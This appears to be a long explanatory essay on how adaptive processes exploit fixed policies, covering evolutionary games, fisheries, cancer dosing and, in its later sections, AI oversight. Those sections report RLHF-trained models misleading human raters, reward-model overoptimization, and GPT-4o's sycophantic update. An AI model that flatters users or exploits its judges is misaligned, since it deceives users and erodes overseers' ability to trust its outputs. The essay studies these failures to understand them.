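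Kumar and colleagues first evolved programs against fixed opponents, running a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs could beat 89.1% of the human-written ones and beat or tie with 96.3%, but on average a single evolved program could beat or tie with only 27.9%. Each evolved program usually won by exploiting weaknesses that many of the other human-written programs did not share.

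The researchers then ran 96 longer contests, each starting from a different human-written program. In every round, the search looked for a new program that did well against the winners of earlier rounds. To keep the search from concentrating on one approach too soon, it saved the best program in each of many categories of behaviour, even if programs in other categories did better. Without this feature, the search produced significantly weaker programs.

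Kumar and colleagues tested the winners against 317 human-written programs that the search had not used as opponents. On average, later winners beat or tied with more of these programs than earlier winners did. One winner, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80.13% of them and beat or tied with 84.54%. Winners from separate contests also became more alike in how they performed against these programs, though not in their code. This convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many contests.

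When each new program faced only the previous winner, the lineage often went in circles, with one program beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. When new programs faced up to ten earlier winners, there were 77% fewer of these cycles. An agent that revises its policy only in response to the latest exploiter could likewise reopen a weakness it had closed before. It can reduce this risk by checking each revision against the variants that exploited it in the past.

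Only one side adapted at a time, despite the experiment's name, because earlier winners stayed fixed once they joined the list of opponents. The human-written programs used to measure generality were not selected to exploit the winners either. A program that beats most of them could still lose to an opponent developed specifically against it, as KataGo did.

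## Foresight and commitment against a process that cannot anticipate

The Core War programs improved by facing opponents that already existed. An agent with foresight can also prepare for opponents that have not yet evolved, but people often fail to do this, even against organisms that cannot think. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) mentions weeds whose seeds changed in size after farmers began sorting seed, and King James I of Scotland, who heard that cod seemed smaller than before. Catching the larger fish can change the size at which a species first breeds.

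The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others respond. The leading firm does best if it works out their responses before it acts. Stein and colleagues apply this idea to someone who manages an evolving population, such as a fish stock, a crop pest or a tumour. The manager is the leader and can reason, while the population follows, adapting only to what the manager has already done.

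The manager could follow any of three strategies. With a naive strategy, he takes the strongest action available and ignores how the population will change. With a Nash strategy, he allows for changes in the population's size but treats its traits as given. He keeps choosing the best action against the current population, which keeps adapting to him, until neither side can gain by changing alone. With a Stackelberg strategy, he predicts the population size and traits that each action would eventually produce, then picks the action with the best long-term result.

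### A fishery where extra effort reduces the catch

Stein and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of a fishery. Each fish has a trait, v, such as its choice of habitat, that affects how well it feeds and how easy it is to catch. Fish with v = 0 feed best, and they are also the easiest to catch because people have designed their boats and nets for them. If all the fish have trait v, the water can support 10,000e^(−v²/0.3025) of them. A fishing effort of m catches them at a rate of me^(−v²/0.25) per fish. The stock's growth rate per fish is 1, minus the stock as a fraction of what the water can support, minus the catch rate per fish. The manager's profit is his catch minus 500m, the cost of fishing.

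While the fish stay at v = 0, the stock settles at 10,000(1 − m), and the profit is 10,000m(1 − m) − 500m. An effort of m = 0.475 maximizes profit, at about 2,256.

But an effort of 0.475 is high enough to make the fish evolve. A fish with a small value of v lowers its rate of capture by about 4mv², but its growth rate falls by about 3.3(1 − m)v² because it feeds less well. Selection therefore favours evasion when m is above about 0.4525. The fish then evolve to be harder to catch until the manager takes the same fraction of the stock as he would with an effort of 0.4525. Effort above that level adds to his costs and leaves him with a smaller stock, because evasive fish feed less well.

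The model's equations imply the following long-term results. The figures for the naive strategy assume that the maximum effort is 1 and that the fish adapt before the stock collapses.

| Strategy | What the manager predicts | Effort | Stock | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 1.00 | 2,843 | 786 |
| Nash | Size of the stock | 0.643 | 4,095 | 1,531 |
| Stackelberg | Size and traits of the stock | 0.4525 | 5,475 | 2,251 |

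The naive manager works more than twice as hard as the manager with foresight and earns about a third as much.

The Nash manager loses profit through a series of sensible adjustments. Suppose he starts with an effort of 0.475. Once the fish have adapted, his profit is about 2,142. The best effort against these fish is 0.496, which raises his profit to 2,146. The fish then adapt again, and his profit drops to 2,048, about 94 units below where it was before he adjusted. Further adjustments eventually take him to an effort of 0.643. A guarantee of low regret would not protect him, because regret compares his effort with other efforts against the same fish.

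The best policy in this model is to hold fishing effort constant at 0.4525. The manager with foresight does this and earns almost 50% more than the manager who keeps revising his effort. He gives up about five units that he could have earned at first by fishing a little harder, and in return the fish remain easy to catch.

Keeping to this effort is a commitment, because the manager can always make a small short-term gain by abandoning it. A firm's commitment affects its rivals only if they believe it. Fish, however, evolve in response to the effort the manager actually makes, so he cannot influence them with a threat and does not have to convince them of anything. One season of heavier fishing would probably make little difference, but repeated exceptions would change which fish survive.

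Foresight gives the manager no advantage when the manager's choice does not affect how the population evolves. Stein and colleagues prove that the Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide in this case. If fishing cost 1,000m instead of 500m, for example, the best effort against the original fish would be 0.45, just too low for selection to favor evasion. A manager who ignored evolution would therefore choose the same effort as one who anticipated it.

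The two strategies can also coincide when the manager cares only about population size. If competition depends only on how crowded the population is, selection favours the trait that makes the population largest under the current policy. Near that maximum, a small change in the trait hardly affects population size, so the manager gains nothing by predicting the change.

### A dosing rule for prostate cancer

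A tumour is also an evolving population, and a doctor's treatment determines which of its cells do well. For cancers that have spread, doctors usually give the highest drug dose the patient can tolerate. This kills the drug-sensitive cells, but it also frees any resistant cells from competition, so they can multiply quickly.

In *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) tested a different rule, which they call adaptive therapy. Their 17 patients had prostate cancer that had spread and was growing despite treatment to suppress testosterone. Each man also took the drug abiraterone until his blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that indicates how much cancer is present, had fallen by more than half. He then stopped until his PSA returned to its original level, and started again.

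The rule for pausing treatment comes from a mathematical model of competition between cancer cells. Resistance uses up resources, so resistant cells should do worse than sensitive ones when there is no drug. A pause in treatment gives the sensitive cells time to recover and crowd out the resistant ones. The doctor spares sensitive cells that the drug could kill, predicting that resistant ones would replace them.

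With adaptive therapy, the patients' cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress on scans, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men who took the drug continuously. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy and 31.3 months with continuous treatment. The men on adaptive therapy were off the drug 46% of the time on average. In four of them, the cancer had still not progressed after 53 to 70 months.

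Zhang and colleagues found their comparison group by searching the hospital's records for men who met the trial's conditions but had chosen standard treatment, rather than by assigning patients at random. Men who choose an experimental treatment may differ from those who don't, and the trial's patients also had more frequent blood tests. The difference between the groups is large, but a small, unrandomised study cannot show how much of it the dosing rule caused.

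A later trial is repeating the protocol with nearly 200 patients, according to *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* (Salvioli, Garjani and colleagues, 2024). *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial began in 2023 in the Netherlands and Australia and that its results were still pending in May 2025. It also warns that letting a tumour regrow carries risks, including new mutations, further spread and severe symptoms.

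Pausing treatment does not seem to be enough. In an earlier trial, researchers randomly assigned men to continuous or intermittent suppression of testosterone, and neither was shown to be better. The men in the intermittent group first had eight months of continuous treatment and could pause only if their PSA had fallen to a normal level. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this nearly eliminated the sensitive cells, leaving too few to hold back the resistant ones. Another study used fixed eight-month intervals, which the simulations suggest were too long.

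The comparison fits the prediction that a pause helps only if enough sensitive cells are still alive when it begins. It does not directly test one schedule against another, because these explanations came after the first trial's results and both earlier studies treated prostate cancer at a different stage.

Adaptive therapy is a fixed policy in the sense used here. The dose changes, but the doctor uses the same rule throughout to make treatment decisions from PSA readings. The intermittent schedules were also fixed, but Zhang and colleagues chose the adaptive rule by simulating how the tumour would respond to it.

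A constant dose can also reflect foresight. Salvioli and colleagues modelled tumours that a doctor could stabilise but not cure, and looked for the best constant dose. They measured quality of life by tumour size, resistance and drug toxicity. A doctor who predicted how resistance would evolve chose a lower dose than one who only adjusted to the resistance already present, and achieved a better quality of life with less resistance. The maximum dose gave the worst quality of life and the most resistance. These results come from a model, so they don't show that a constant dose would work as well in patients.

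### Extortion by a fixed strategy

The fisherman and the doctor hold back to keep a population from evolving in an unwanted direction. A fixed policy can also lead an adapting opponent to hand over most of the gains from cooperation.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered such policies in a game where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

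Suppose one player, X, bases each choice only on the previous round. She cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, and 7/26 if only her opponent did. If both defected, she defects. Press and Dyson prove that, whatever her opponent, Y, does, her average score will exceed 1 by three times as much as his. They call this an extortionate strategy with an extortion factor of three.

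If Y always defects, X soon does the same, and both average 1. If Y always cooperates, X stops cooperating after 4/26 of the rounds in which she cooperated and starts again after 7/26 of those in which she defected. In the long run, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. Y averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91. X gets the same 1.91 from those rounds and another 5 × 4/11 from the rest, totaling 3.73.

Since a score of 1.91 is better than 1, Y does best by cooperating fully, even though X gains far more. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who made small changes to his strategy whenever they raised his score. With an extortion factor of five, he ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 against X's 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that every such path must lead to full cooperation.

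Press and Dyson show that a longer memory gives Y no advantage over an opponent who remembers only the last round. He also can't escape by changing his strategy quickly. The only ability that might help is realising that X could change her strategy too. He could then refuse to cooperate, at a loss to both of them, in the hope that she would demand less. This would fail if X had set her strategy and would not revise it.

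There is still a limit to how greedy X can be, because as she raises the extortion factor, Y's best score falls towards 1 and he has less and less reason to cooperate. She can also use a different strategy that fixes his average score at any level between 1 and 3, however he plays. By slowly changing that level in response to his behaviour, she could reward whatever behaviour she liked and steer his evolution.

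This reverses the positions of the cuckoo and its host. X keeps her policy fixed and profits as the other side blindly adapts, because she has chosen a policy that makes the other side's best response benefit her.

### When extortion fails

Extortioners do badly against each other. If each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything, and both score 1. In a large population of extortioners, a lone player who always cooperates averages 1.91, while the extortioners mostly meet each other and average little more than 1. With these payoffs and an extortion factor of three, the cooperator outscores the extortioners once the population exceeds four.

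Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, reached a similar conclusion for a much wider range of strategies. Extortion could persist in very small populations, but more generous strategies replaced it in large ones. Extortion also helped cooperation evolve, by giving the descendants of defectors a reason to cooperate. Removing extortionate strategies from the simulations lowered average scores at every population size.

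Extortion is one of the zero-determinant strategies. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that any advantage extortioners gained by recognising and sparing one another would not last, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

An opponent can also commit to a strategy. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, searched for fixed strategies against which an extortioner scores less the more she demands. They call these strategies unbending. Some are generous, meaning the player ensures he never outscores his opponent.

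For example, Y could play so that his average score always falls short of 3, the score for full cooperation, by twice as much as X's does. If X uses an extortion factor of three, she averages 2.2 and he averages 1.4. If she lowers the factor to two, she averages 2.33 and he averages 1.67. As the factor approaches one, both averages approach 3. If X adjusts the factor to raise her own score, she will therefore end up offering a fair split.

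Until X responds, refusing to give in earns Y 1.4 instead of 1.91. If she never changes her strategy, he never recovers the difference. Commitment is worthwhile for either player only if the other can still adapt. If both have committed, both do worse than they would by cooperating fairly.

People seem to resist extortion even when resistance can't succeed. Chen and Fu describe experiments in which volunteers played against computer programs with fixed extortionate strategies. The programs outscored the volunteers, but the volunteers cooperated much less, which also reduced the programs' scores. Chen and Fu attribute this resistance to a concern for fairness. That concern would help a player against an extortioner who could learn, but these programs were unable to learn.

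Chen and Fu show that the payoffs also matter, because an extortioner can end up with less than her opponent if the two players' combined payoff is lower when only one defects than when both do. X therefore needs to be right about the game as well as about Y. No strategy seems to remove the need for this knowledge. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse conditions.

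### The Red King effect

A species can benefit from staying the same even though it has no foresight and has made no commitment. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, studied mutualism, in which two species benefit each other but may conflict over how to divide the benefit. They found that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share.

In a simplified example, partners from two species have three units to share, and each demands either one or two. A modest partner demands one and always gets it. A demanding partner gets two if the other is modest and nothing if the other is demanding too. Modest partners therefore get more on average if fewer than half of the other species are modest.

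Suppose 40% of each species is modest at the start. Modest members do better in both species, but the faster-evolving species soon becomes more than half modest, while the slower one has hardly changed. From then on, members of the slower species do better by demanding two units. Eventually they get two units from every partnership, and their partners get one.

If 60% of each species is modest at the start, the result reverses. Demanding two initially does better in both species, so the faster one becomes demanding first, and the slower one then does better by being modest. Slowness is therefore an advantage only when the first species to respond gains by conceding. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) likewise found that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could shift the advantage between the slower and faster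 species in either direction.

Corals and the faster-evolving algae that live inside them may be a natural example. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* discusses this possibility but notes that the theory may need changing, because each coral colony has many algal partners. Testing it will also require data on how both partners vary.

A host cannot obtain the same benefit from a cuckoo by staying as it is. In a mutualism, the faster-evolving species comes to take less because it would lose more if the partnership failed. A cuckoo chick needs its host to keep feeding it, but the cuckoo gains nothing from the survival of the host's own brood, so selection does not favour cuckoos that take less from a host that never changes.

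### Policies fixed by neglect and by choice

The female flies in Rice's experiment and the fishery manager with foresight both had fixed policies. The manager chose a level of fishing effort by comparing the fish that different levels would produce, but nobody had checked whether the females' responses would still work as the males changed. Someone who knew only that both policies were fixed could not tell which was safe.

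The argument that any fixed policy is a target for a process that runs enough trials is therefore much stronger against a policy fixed by neglect. An agent that chose its policy by predicting what would evolve has already allowed for some of the variants those trials will produce, but it is still vulnerable to variants it did not predict. For example, the fishery model includes only one trait, so the manager could not use it to predict that fish would evolve to breed at a smaller size.

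He may also misjudge the trait he does consider. Suppose he thinks that a shift to v = 0.2 reduces a fish's risk of capture by 15%, but the true reduction is 22% (the 0.25 in the formula should be 0.16). Selection then favors evasion at any effort above about 0.346, so his chosen effort of 0.4525 is too high. The fish become harder to catch, and his profit settles at about 1,737. He could have earned about 2,090 by choosing 0.346.

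His mistake loses him about 17% of the possible profit. A Nash manager would do much worse with the same fish. He would keep increasing his effort to the maximum of 1, and his profit would fall to about 790. In this case, a commitment based on a moderately wrong prediction is more profitable than constant revision that ignores evolution.

The committed manager could recover the lost profit by noticing that his prediction had failed. He expected the fish to stay at v = 0, so a lasting shift shows that his model is wrong. If he then chooses the best effort against the current fish, he will raise it to about 0.60 and make matters worse. If he instead corrects his estimate of how easily fish escape and predicts their evolution again, he will lower his effort to about 0.35, and the fish will evolve back towards v = 0.

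An extortioner could also misjudge her opponent. If she expects Y to climb towards higher scores but he plays the generous unbending strategy, she will average 2.2 instead of 3.73. She would have done better to cooperate fairly and get 3.

In the prostate cancer trial, a wrong estimate could have made the treatment useless. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, resistant cells grow at a rate proportional to 1 − (R + αS)/10,000, where R and S are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells. The number α measures how strongly a sensitive cell competes with a resistant one, relative to how strongly resistant cells compete with each other. While resistant cells are rare, they decline only if there are more than 10,000/α sensitive cells.

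Before the trial, the researchers assumed that α was about two, so resistant cells would decline only if there were more than 5,000 sensitive ones. A value of about six later fitted the patients' results, which lowers the threshold to about 1,700. If α had been 0.8, the threshold would have been 12,500, more cells than the tumour can hold in this model, so the pauses could never have reduced the resistant population.

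The simulations show the same pattern. Adaptive therapy fails when α is 0.8 and delays resistance when α is two. When α is six, three or four well-timed cycles nearly eliminate the resistant cells. The researchers' original estimate was wrong by a factor of three, but the new estimate is better for patients. It is also uncertain, because it assumes the same value for every patient.

Even with α at six, most of the patients' cancers eventually progressed. The simulations suggest that the doctors often stopped the drug too late. The protocol required a scan before each pause, and scans took place only every three months, so some men continued treatment for weeks or months after their PSA had halved. In some cases, PSA fell below 10% of its original level. By then, few sensitive cells remained to compete with the resistant ones. The simulations also suggest that stopping after a 20% fall in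 PSA would have worked better than waiting for a 50% fall.

Zhang and colleagues want each patient to have a separate model that doctors update throughout treatment. This is compatible with commitment, because the doctor changes the rule if the tumour stops responding as the model predicted, not merely because a higher dose would shrink it faster. To do the same, the fishery manager would have to measure how easily his fish escape as well as how much he earns, because he could not tell from a fall in profit alone whether to fish more or less.

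## AI systems as overseers and as targets of selection

An overseer is a person or AI system whose judgements determine which outputs, models or behaviours survive. People who train AI systems have this effect through the ratings they give, whatever they intend, much as a fishery manager's choice of nets affects which fish breed. The overseer is therefore in the position of a target that selection can exploit, like a bird that decides which eggs to keep.

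Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of two responses they prefer, and developers use these comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences. The chatbot then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

Training on an overseer's ratings favours a response that only looks good to the overseer as strongly as one that is good. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 kinds of mistake, all equally common, and the overseer notices 95 of them. Training makes those 95 rarer. If it eventually removes them, the overseer will miss every mistake that remains, although she is as perceptive as before and the chatbot never tried to deceive her.

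Overseers also choose between whole models, for example when a company tests several versions on users and releases the most popular. Each version is then a trial, and the developers' choice can favour versions that benefit from users' mistakes even if the developers don't know why users prefer them.

### Reward models and true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimization can go before it makes responses worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, and then optimized language models against the smaller models. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 generation.

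As optimization continued, the smaller judge's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the simpler of the two methods, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the judge picks the one it scores highest. The true reward then followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the responses from those the language model usually writes, and α and β depend on the judge. The square of d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000.

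According to this formula, the true reward peaks at a distance of α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If it peaks when the judge picks the best of 100 responses, picking the best of about 5 million would cancel the whole gain. A better judge with the same α and half the β would reach its peak at about 5 million responses, and its highest true reward would be twice as large. A moderate improvement in the judge could therefore allow a far larger search before the true reward starts to fall, as it did for the essay judge with normally distributed errors.

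Larger judges were harder to exploit. Each tenfold increase in size lowered β by roughly the same amount, for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the true reward followed a slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d).

Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise in the judge's scores reduces α. With noise alone, the true reward rises more slowly than the judge's score but never falls. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike any in the judge's training data, which increase β. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where extra length helps.

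The size of the language model being judged mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because its responses were better to begin with. But for both models, the true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the judge's score and the true reward was almost the same. This comparison covers only two sizes. The researchers also suspected that judges with equal accuracy on ordinary comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whether the accuracy came from size or data, but they found only weak evidence for this.

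The large reward model in the experiment was correct by definition, so the results don't capture any difference between what raters choose and what people actually want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail once models can do this, and models have become much more capable since 2022.

Some training methods adjust the language model directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. But correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so the models were probably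 exploiting other features too.

### More data and larger judges

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward. The researchers trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each judge then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

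The researchers also proved a limit on how much any judge can achieve with a given amount of data. In their model, a judge learns nothing about a response that did not appear in a comparison. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are suitable answers to a particular prompt. The judge can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates. If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

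This limit rises very slowly. If pM is 500, the gain cannot exceed 3.7σ. With 100 times as many comparisons, it cannot exceed 4.8σ, only 29% more.

The results showed similar diminishing returns. When the comparisons contained no errors, the formula's dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest true reward. The fit was almost as good when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so these results do not establish the exact formula. Both formulas imply that each further improvement needs many times more data.

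In the theory, a judge that generalises better has a larger p. Since p matters only when multiplied by M, a judge that generalised 100 times as widely would also raise the limit by only 29%. This probably understates what intelligence can do, because the theory treats the quality of each response as independent of all others. A judge in the theory so can't work out whether a new response is good, but a capable judge can check a calculation it has never seen. The limit therefore applies better to a judge that relies on past preferences than to one that can verify answers.

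Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern at all three sizes, but even their largest judge was much smaller than today's leading models, so their results don't settle whether a leading model would be hard to exploit as a judge. Still, the results suggest that collecting more preferences is a slow way to make a judge safer.

### Human raters after RLHF

Human overseers can check answers, but they often have little time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. In one task, models with seven billion parameters answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (units of text, often parts of words) and argued for their answers. In the other, they wrote short programs.

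For the questions, the researchers trained reward models on general human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and on human evaluations of arguments for this task. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Since their raters usually tested programs with a few simple inputs, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of its tests.

They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

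| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Rater error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The raters did not seem to be making less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

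After training, the models' mistakes were more convincing. Their arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, became more consistent, and the false evidence became more plausible. Incorrect programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people much less often, which suggests that the flaws in the training signal caused the problem.

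Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute much of this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. After reviewing the code, they concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Readers of a forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, argue over how realistic the original setup was.

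The figures in the table are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues do not question the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But that incentive matters only if training produces misleading behavior, and their corrected experiment suggests that it may not always do so.

### The GPT-4o update

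A similar problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

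Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same judgement as the new training signal. Both depended on whether responses pleased users at the time, so a flaw that went undetected in training was likely to go undetected in the trial too. The expert testers were judging something different, which may be why they noticed a problem.

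OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's general instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The response was fast, but it depended on people noticing the problem, which the thumbs-up data alone would not have revealed.

Some users may have wanted only encouragement, like the breeder who wanted an appealing dog. A user was exploited if he wanted an honest opinion about a business plan and rated flattery highly because he mistook it for one. OpenAI's account does not show how many users were in each group.

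### Choosing the best of many private versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking that companies use to advertise their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests between 243 models and found that some companies could test several versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

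Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the same model to see how much a company could gain by testing many versions and publishing the highest score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

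Real versions also differ in quality. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models scoring between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing the version that visitors prefer is not exploitation in itself. The paper's simulation is less helpful because its figures conflict. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

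Companies can also train on the questions and votes from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. This advantage would remain even if the organisers collected enough votes to make every score precise.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before release. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why the site showed some models much less often than others. The next month, the organisers published a policy promising consistent treatment, but the researchers still found large differences in early 2025. On its busiest day, a model from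 Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while one from the smaller company Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%.

### Fixed weights and identical copies

AI systems can also become targets of selection that their developers do not control. Suppose many people ask the same language model to choose products for them, and sellers copy the descriptions it tends to pick. If the model mistakenly favors some kind of description, that kind will spread.

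A model's parameters, or weights, usually stay the same while people use it, and every copy shares them. If one description in a million exploits a weakness in the model, a single copy that reads 100 new descriptions a day will take about 27 years on average to encounter one. Ten thousand copies that each read 100 different descriptions a day will encounter one about once a day. That description will then work on every copy.

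Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a description may succeed only some of the time. This randomness slows selection but doesn't stop it. A description that succeeds 12% of the time will still displace one that succeeds 10% of the time.

A model with fixed weights can still respond to losses in a limited way. If a user complains that a product did not match its description, the model can take the complaint into account for the rest of the conversation. Strictly, its policy has not changed, because the earlier conversation is part of its input. The effect is much like revising the policy, but it ends with the conversation and does not extend to other copies of the model.

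Some systems also keep a memory of earlier conversations with a user, which can preserve a lesson for longer, though usually only for that user. Memory can also preserve the wrong lesson, such as what pleased the user, and the system could then become easier to exploit the longer they talk. OpenAI reported that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory generally increased it.

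An update to the weights is revision in the full sense, except that developers usually make it rather than the system itself. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average. It can change the instructions given to every copy much faster than that, as it did that Sunday in April. Both kinds of change can reach all copies at once, leaving no inexperienced copies to exploit, whereas every breeding season has young, inexperienced warblers. But a bad update spreads just as widely, and the developer has to learn about a loss before it can correct the cause.

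### Detectors against new adversaries

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system stays fixed while its opponents adapt. The systems were detectors that try to identify accounts belonging to state-backed influence campaigns. The study used records of 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive, 12 of them for training, and simulated campaign accounts that could choose the emotion, type and timing of their posts.

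One detector trained only on the archived campaigns. Another trained against adversaries that all started from the same policy and adapted as the detector did. Two more trained against adversaries with different starting policies and goals, one facing them in random order and the other from easiest to hardest.

Tian and Rizoiu then froze all four detectors and trained new adversaries against each one for 100 rounds. The adversaries had no access to a detector's internal calculations or to how close it was to flagging them. They learned from whether they had escaped detection, so the process was nearly blind, although it used gradient training instead of random mutation. Tian and Rizoiu repeated this from three starting policies and recorded how often each detector missed the adversaries.

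In the worst case, the detector trained only on the archive missed 81% of them, and the detector trained against one kind of adversary missed 64%. Training against the varied population reduced the miss rate to 37% when the adversaries came in random order and 23% when they came in order from easiest to hardest. In a separate test against earlier adversaries, this last detector wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary accounts, compared with 12% for the one trained on the archive, so it did not miss fewer adversaries simply by flagging more accounts indiscriminately.

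Training a detector against one kind of adversary can give only narrow protection. The detector trained this way missed 31% of new adversaries that began from the same starting policy as the ones it had trained against, but 64% of those that began by copying the archived campaigns.

Adaptation still helped the adversaries against the best detector. Those that began by copying the archived campaigns raised its miss rate from 15% to 23%, and the other two kinds raised it by six percentage points each. An opponent with more than 100 rounds might do better, as the later attacks on KataGo did. The simulated adversaries had only three kinds of choice, whereas a real campaign can change its message, recruit real people or move to another website.

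A campaign also has to attract readers, which can limit how well it hides. When the researchers rewarded adversaries only for the reactions that a model predicted their posts would get, the adversaries returned to habits that had exposed earlier campaigns. A fixed detector's performance against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Selection for one goal can therefore make variants easier to catch, if achieving that goal requires something the target already recognises.

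### Four ways to protect an overseer

The detector study supports improving the judge, which reduces the number of weaknesses that selection can exploit. Most of the improvement came from training against varied, adaptive opponents instead of past examples. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. A judge that learns from planted errors may therefore not recognise the errors that selection produces.

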